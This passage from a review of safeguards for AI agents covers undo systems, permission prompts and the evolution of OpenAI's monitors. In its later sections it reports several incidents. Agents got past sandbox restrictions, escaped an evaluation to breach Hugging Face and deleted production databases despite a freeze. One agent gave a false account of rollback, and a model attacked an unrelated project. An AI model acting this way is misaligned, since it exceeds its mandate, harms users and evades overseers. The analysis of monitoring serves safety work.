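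Trofimov and Novikov found that attempts at recovery often caused new harm. They examined 143 cases in which an agent's code had failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. In 30 of these, the agent did something harmful as it carried on: 20 duplicated an action, four destroyed existing data and six took a wrong new action. Some agents, for example, emptied a shopping cart the user had already filled. In all 30 cases, the damage remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they had sampled the cases, Trofimov and Novikov estimated a harm rate of 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Many of the agents used models from 2024, and a single small model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied most of the newer cases, so the rate for current leading models could be quite different.

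Payment systems prevent duplicates by giving each operation an identifier. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the system returns the earlier result instead of charging the customer again. In a small pilot of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked the agent to supply the identifiers, but harm did not detectably fall, because the agent gave the repeated operation a new one. They then calculated the effect of having the program derive the identifier from the content of each request. This would have recognised every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after a rejected order. The request alone doesn't show whether the agent is repeating an action by mistake or because the task requires it.

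### Holding effects until the task is checked

A program can avoid much of this repair work by keeping effects provisional while the task runs. In Cordon, the agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task, then either applies the changes to the original files and releases the messages or discards everything.

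Checking at the end also catches harm that no single step reveals. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a fault by reading a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and uses the summary to draft a message to its colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce which others, so it can trace the message back to the log.

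*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. For example, if an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car and then send a confirmation email, Atomix makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to be made final. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. It also checks that no other agent's earlier work could still change the same bookings.

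The table compares the two systems with Boyang Yan's.

| System | Harm prevented or undone | Added delay | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyang Yan's sandbox | 20 of 20 failed commands rolled back | 1.82 seconds per command in one test | Not measured |
| Cordon | 45 of 45 risky tasks stopped, 15 of 15 rollbacks left the task able to continue | 5.8 seconds per task (23%) if a person approves everything | 90.0%, compared with 87.5% without it |
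| Atomix | 500 of 500 invalid emails held back | Microseconds per action, plus any wait for release | 57% when 30% of actions met a deliberate fault |

Cordon's median rollback took about four milliseconds because it only had to discard the private copy. Ordinary Git commands for restoring files took longer and left a median of 73 differences behind, mostly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a command to remove those files let the task continue in 12 of 15 tests. The remaining failures involved changed file permissions, which Git did not restore.

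Chen and colleagues also tested methods modelled on existing defences. These stopped 14 of the 45 risky tasks, detected five only after the harm and missed 26. However, Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop unfamiliar kinds. The difference in task success in simulated customer service is within the normal variation between runs.

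In the Atomix experiment, the agent using Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks (57%) without leaving errors or duplicates. Restarting from a saved checkpoint completed 16 of 30 (53%), and the other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Of 500 emails that should never have gone out, restarting from a checkpoint let 200 through. Relying on compensation let 400 through, because nothing can compensate for an email that someone has read. Atomix let none through and still delivered all 500 valid emails.

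That result depends on someone having labelled email as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave email the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent. Labelling errors are a realistic concern, given how often Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer disagreed with the draft labels. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If it releases a payment and the confirmation email then fails, the payment has still gone through.

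### Whether undo can replace prior approval

Patil and colleagues argue that people should usually judge an agent's results after it has acted, because code is hard to read and a wrong result is often obvious. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is more informative than checking the recipe. The experiments with people give this some support, and the case for it is stronger when harm is easy to undo.

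The main objection to relying on rollback is that the worst harms are the ones nobody can undo. Suppose an undo system fully repairs 990 of every 1,000 harmful actions. Those 990 would have cost $100 each, while the other ten cost $50,000 each. The system succeeds 99% of the time but prevents only about 17% of the loss. Patil and colleagues accept that some actions, such as sending email, can't be undone, and propose limiting what the agent can reach, for example by letting it read email but not send it. This works, but the user then has to send every email personally.

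A better model may make fewer mistakes, but *Revisable by Design* proves that it cannot make an action easier to reverse once the agent has taken it. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can do that, such as adding a way to cancel orders or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

Undo also works only if someone notices the problem in time. A wrong result may be easier to recognise than a dangerous command, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study still missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

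Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry labels 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that agents seldom take irreversible actions, so requiring prior approval only for those actions need not create many requests. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* similarly requires explicit authorisation for any action that the agent can't compensate for.

An outbox makes this approval easier to give. The agent can edit files freely while the program keeps snapshots, and the user reviews all outgoing messages at the end, when their text and recipients are final. The user still approves each message before it is sent, but has a finished result to judge, which is what Patil and colleagues wanted. This arrangement doesn't suit every task. An agent negotiating a price by email has to read the reply to its first message before it can write the second, so its irreversible actions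 can't wait until the end.

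## What deployed systems and incidents have shown

Companies that run agents in ordinary work see millions of actions, far more than any experiment can include. But usually nobody has established which were harmful, so a company can count approvals and blocks much more easily than mistakes.

### What users do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, a reviewer who blocks only the harmful ones approves 99.9%. OpenAI's Auto-review examines every request it receives and approves about 99%. The planted command in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless approval.

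Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where one settings file always allowed a command that starts another agent with no restrictions.

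A gate's miss rate has to include sessions in which the user has turned it off. Suppose users miss 10% of harmful actions when prompted, but have turned the gate off in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session, 0.75 × 10% + 25% = 32.5% of them get through. A gate that prompts users about fewer actions could therefore stop more harm overall, if users leave it on and it still prompts them about the dangerous ones.

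The 39% of plans that users reject were not necessarily harmful, since a user may just want a different design. Revisions can also raise the rejection rate. A user who rejects two drafts and accepts the third has rejected two-thirds of the plans for that task, even if none of them would have caused harm. To find out how many rejections prevented harm, Anthropic would have to assess what the rejected plans would have done if carried out.

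### Comparing manual approval with auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic graded harm in another set of records, sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database (one that holds a business's live data) and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

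Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The comparison depends heavily on how sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain severe harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63 harmful ones, the share is 2.4%. They might flag more auto mode sessions because, for example, a block by the reviewer makes a session more likely to be flagged. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, but Anthropic published only the percentages, so readers cannot rule out something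 similar.

Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, and users may well have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and those who did would have had more opportunities for severe harm in their manual sessions, even if they were careful.

Other biases probably make auto mode look less safe than it is. Auto mode lets an agent work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong. The grading model might also have treated a user's click on "approve" as a request for the action, which would have removed some harmful actions from the manual total. The experiment with paid testers also favours auto mode, and it avoids most of these problems because both reviewers judged the same commands. The data from real sessions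 add some support to that result but are a poor basis for estimating how much safer auto mode is.

Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more sets of code changes, but early adopters may already have been the busiest programmers.

### What a count of blocks can show

In OpenAI's April 2026 snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, Auto-review denied seven of 720 requests, and the agent had to ask the user after only three of those denials. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, 240 times as often. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the work and the user's sandbox setup.

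The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denied actions were harmful or whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In OpenAI's separate test on real requests, Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if all of them were harmless. Seven denials are also too few to show reliably how often the agent recovers by itself.

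Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block by auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false blocks alone could produce a similar rate. At the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block even if all of them were harmless.

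Descriptions of individual blocks are more informative. Anthropic gives three from its own offices:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
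- A user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

The first of these would have been an irreversible disclosure, so blocking it was far more useful than detecting it afterwards. In all three cases, the agent had a legitimate task and went beyond what the task required. Anthropic chose these examples from an unstated number of blocks, so they show that the reviewer can stop serious harm, but not how often it does.

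### How a long-running model changed OpenAI's monitoring

Auto-review decides before an action runs, but OpenAI also monitors its own agents while they work or after they finish. It changed this monitoring system several times in 2026. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the version OpenAI described in March used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its coding agents' work within 30 minutes of the end of each session. The system had covered tens of millions of interactions. OpenAI's stated aim was to block harmful actions before they ran.

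A review after the session can reveal a recurring problem or warn someone to restore a file. It can do little about an agent that works for days, because the 30-minute period starts only when the session ends.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an agent that often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up. The agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

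In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only in Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's guidelines asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got past its sandbox restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Closing the submission could not undo the disclosure of the method, so the action would be irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's test.

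In another case, the model took a series of steps towards obtaining other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been given. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was avoiding a check, so a reviewer who read that text could have recognised the purpose more easily than one who judged each command separately.

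OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on. It gave users a better view of what the agent had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session, so that the user can examine what happened and decide whether the agent may continue.

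Under this arrangement, a person has to make a judgement much less often than if every action needed approval, and has a reason to look closely when they do. But the user wants the task finished and may be tempted to dismiss the alert. OpenAI's article includes no figures for how often users let a paused session continue or how often they were right to do so.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

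One of those misses was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it took effect. The low-severity rating is reasonable given the damage, but it fits the agent's decision less well, since the agent did not choose the timeout. The continuation audits described earlier score how far an agent exceeded its mandate separately from the result, so they might have rated the same command as much more serious.

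OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

### Whether better monitoring is enough

The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argued that the response did not fix the main problem. The model had prioritized finishing its task over following its instructions and doing what the user plainly wanted. Better monitoring would catch more of its attempts, but its motivation to make them would remain. In thezvi's view, a developer who keeps patching individual failures will eventually face a more capable model that avoids the monitors too.

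OpenAI gave the model new training and says this reduced its tendency to take unwanted actions. thezvi doubts that the model took these actions because it forgot its instructions, since it seemed to know which restrictions it was avoiding. If forgetting was the main cause, the model should make far fewer attempts after the new training, even with no monitor running. The number should fall much less if the model remembered its instructions but gave the task priority.

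The published replay does not show which of these explanations is correct, because OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught but not how often the model still tried. A count of attempts before and after training, on tasks the model had not seen, would be much better evidence. Until a developer has that evidence, it makes sense to treat a monitor as protection against a model that may still misbehave, and to limit what the model can reach.

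### From reviewing sessions to interrupting them

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those evaluations. Better monitors would therefore have made no difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that the company had concentrated on agents in internal use and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work.

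The table compares the successive systems. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describe the October version.

| OpenAI's description | Work covered | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
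| July 2026 | The long-running model | During the session, with a power to pause it |
| August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools | Continuous screening, with an alert intended within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing |
| October 2026 | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of Codex | For frontier training and Codex, after each turn, moving towards at least every 30 minutes |

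In the August system, detectors examine the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly thorough AI investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed a problem. Under ordinary asynchronous review, the agent keeps running until someone proves that something is wrong.

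OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, or $20 for a task that uses $100 of computation. Suppose a harmful outcome would cost $50,000 and the monitor would stop 80% of such outcomes in time. By the condition for reviewing first, ignoring false alarms, the monitor is worth its cost if more than about one task in 2,000 would otherwise end in such harm. That is much easier to argue for an agent with access to a company's internal network than for one that formats text in a sandbox.

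In the October version, the detectors also send a random 5% of the activity they classify as harmless to the next stage. This helps find recurring problems. If the detectors miss 60 instances of one kind of misbehaviour, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 5% for a single instance. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the detectors and go straight to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. In some sensitive work, a final stage compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, so it does not rely only on what the agent wrote.

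OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring system because of this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

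An incident in September was a more demanding test because it was new. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the monitoring in use in July had gaps.

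The system is much faster than it was in March, but its reviews still happen while the agent acts or afterward. An 18-minute response is easily fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes 30 hours, but too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in nine seconds.

### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

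In April 2026 another agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test copy. A single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the live data and the recent backups, which were on the same volume.

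PocketOS had a usable backup, but it was three months old. Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The table's entries on what each kind of check would have done are judgements based on these accounts. Nobody has replayed either incident to test them.

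| Check | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of the action | Would have stopped it, if the software had enforced the freeze | Uncertain, because the user might also have thought the volume was only for testing |
| AI reviewer | Probably would have stopped it, since the freeze ruled out any change | Probably would have stopped it, since nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Tripwire on deleting databases or storage | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
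| Restricted access | Would have stopped it, if the agent could reach only a test database | Would have stopped it, if the agent's access key had covered only the test copy |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | Would not have stopped it, but recovery limited the damage | Would have kept the data available |

Reading the agent's reasoning might have helped in either case, but the published accounts contain only explanations the agents wrote afterwards. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it wrote that it had panicked, but this answer to his question may have little connection with what caused the deletion. The agent's statement about rollback was wrong. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge what the agent tells him, and a company planning for recovery should likewise test its backups directly instead of asking the agent whether they work.

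Approving a plan in advance would probably not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The agent deleted the volume in response to a problem it ran into during the work, so there would have been no reason to mention the deletion in a plan written at the start. An approval prompt for the deletion itself would have needed to show that the volume held live data. If it had shown only the volume's identifier, the user would have had to know how Railway shares volumes between environments, which the agent itself got wrong.

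Restricting access would have prevented the deletion even if no one had noticed the mistake. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the access key was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Separate databases protect every user by default, including one who has misunderstood what the agent is about to do, while the planning mode protects only users who remember to select it.

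Railway already had a suitable safeguard on its website, where it kept the data from a deleted volume for 48 hours. But the agent used the API, the interface for software, where deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Immediate deletion made some sense when programs did only what a developer had written in advance. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. A company that gives an agent access to its systems should check which protections exist only on the screens that people use.

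### When a model can identify the harm and still acts

Telling an agent to consider the harm before it acts may not be enough to prevent such incidents, even if the agent can clearly list the rules it broke, as the PocketOS agent did after deleting the database. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

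In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

An agent that can recognise harm therefore may not act on that recognition. A developer might get more use from this ability by asking a model, in a separate call, whether an action would be harmful, and having the surrounding program block the action if the answer is yes. An AI reviewer works this way, and in the office simulation by Canale and Soulis, a model did well at supervising mistakes it had made itself. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test such a gate, so this use of their finding is plausible but unproven.

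### What companies' own records can establish

Data from deployed systems are most useful for measuring the burden that review places on users. OpenAI can count how many requests reach a user, and Anthropic can count how often users turn off approval prompts. A laboratory study could not measure these habits as well, because participants in a short session have little reason to change their settings. The data are much less useful for measuring how much harm a check prevents, because a harmful action that nobody notices looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

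OpenAI reported no serious circumvention after it restored access to the long-running model. If the report covered 1,000 independent sessions and the monitors would have noticed every serious case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% of sessions, at 95% confidence. If the monitors notice only half of such cases, the upper limit rises to about 0.6%. OpenAI's article gives neither the number of sessions nor the detection rate, so readers cannot calculate the actual limit.

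Public incidents have the opposite selection problem. People hear about a deleted database because its owner posts about it, but they don't hear about thousands of uneventful sessions or the losses that companies prefer to keep quiet. Two deletions are too few to estimate how often agents delete data, but they are enough to identify a missing safeguard. Railway learned from a single deletion that its undo feature did not cover requests from programs.

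Nearly all the records come from companies describing their own products. These companies have published unflattering results, including OpenAI's account of its long-running model's behaviour and Anthropic's finding that auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. But each company still decides which sessions to examine, how to grade them and when to publish.

Outside investigators depend on AI companies for access. In an article on the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research only six days at its offices, limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, and withheld the model largely responsible. It also asked why OpenAI had preserved only about 90% of the logs of the agents' activity. Depending on which hours the missing logs cover, an investigator may be unable to establish when a reviewer could first have stopped the agents.

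Companies could make their field data much more informative without publishing private sessions. When Anthropic changes a default setting, it could switch a random set of accounts first and compare harm across all their sessions with harm across all sessions in the remaining accounts. This would avoid the bias that arises when users choose their own mode. A company could also let outsiders grade a random sample of the actions its reviewer approved. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action, though the graders would need enough context to recognise it.
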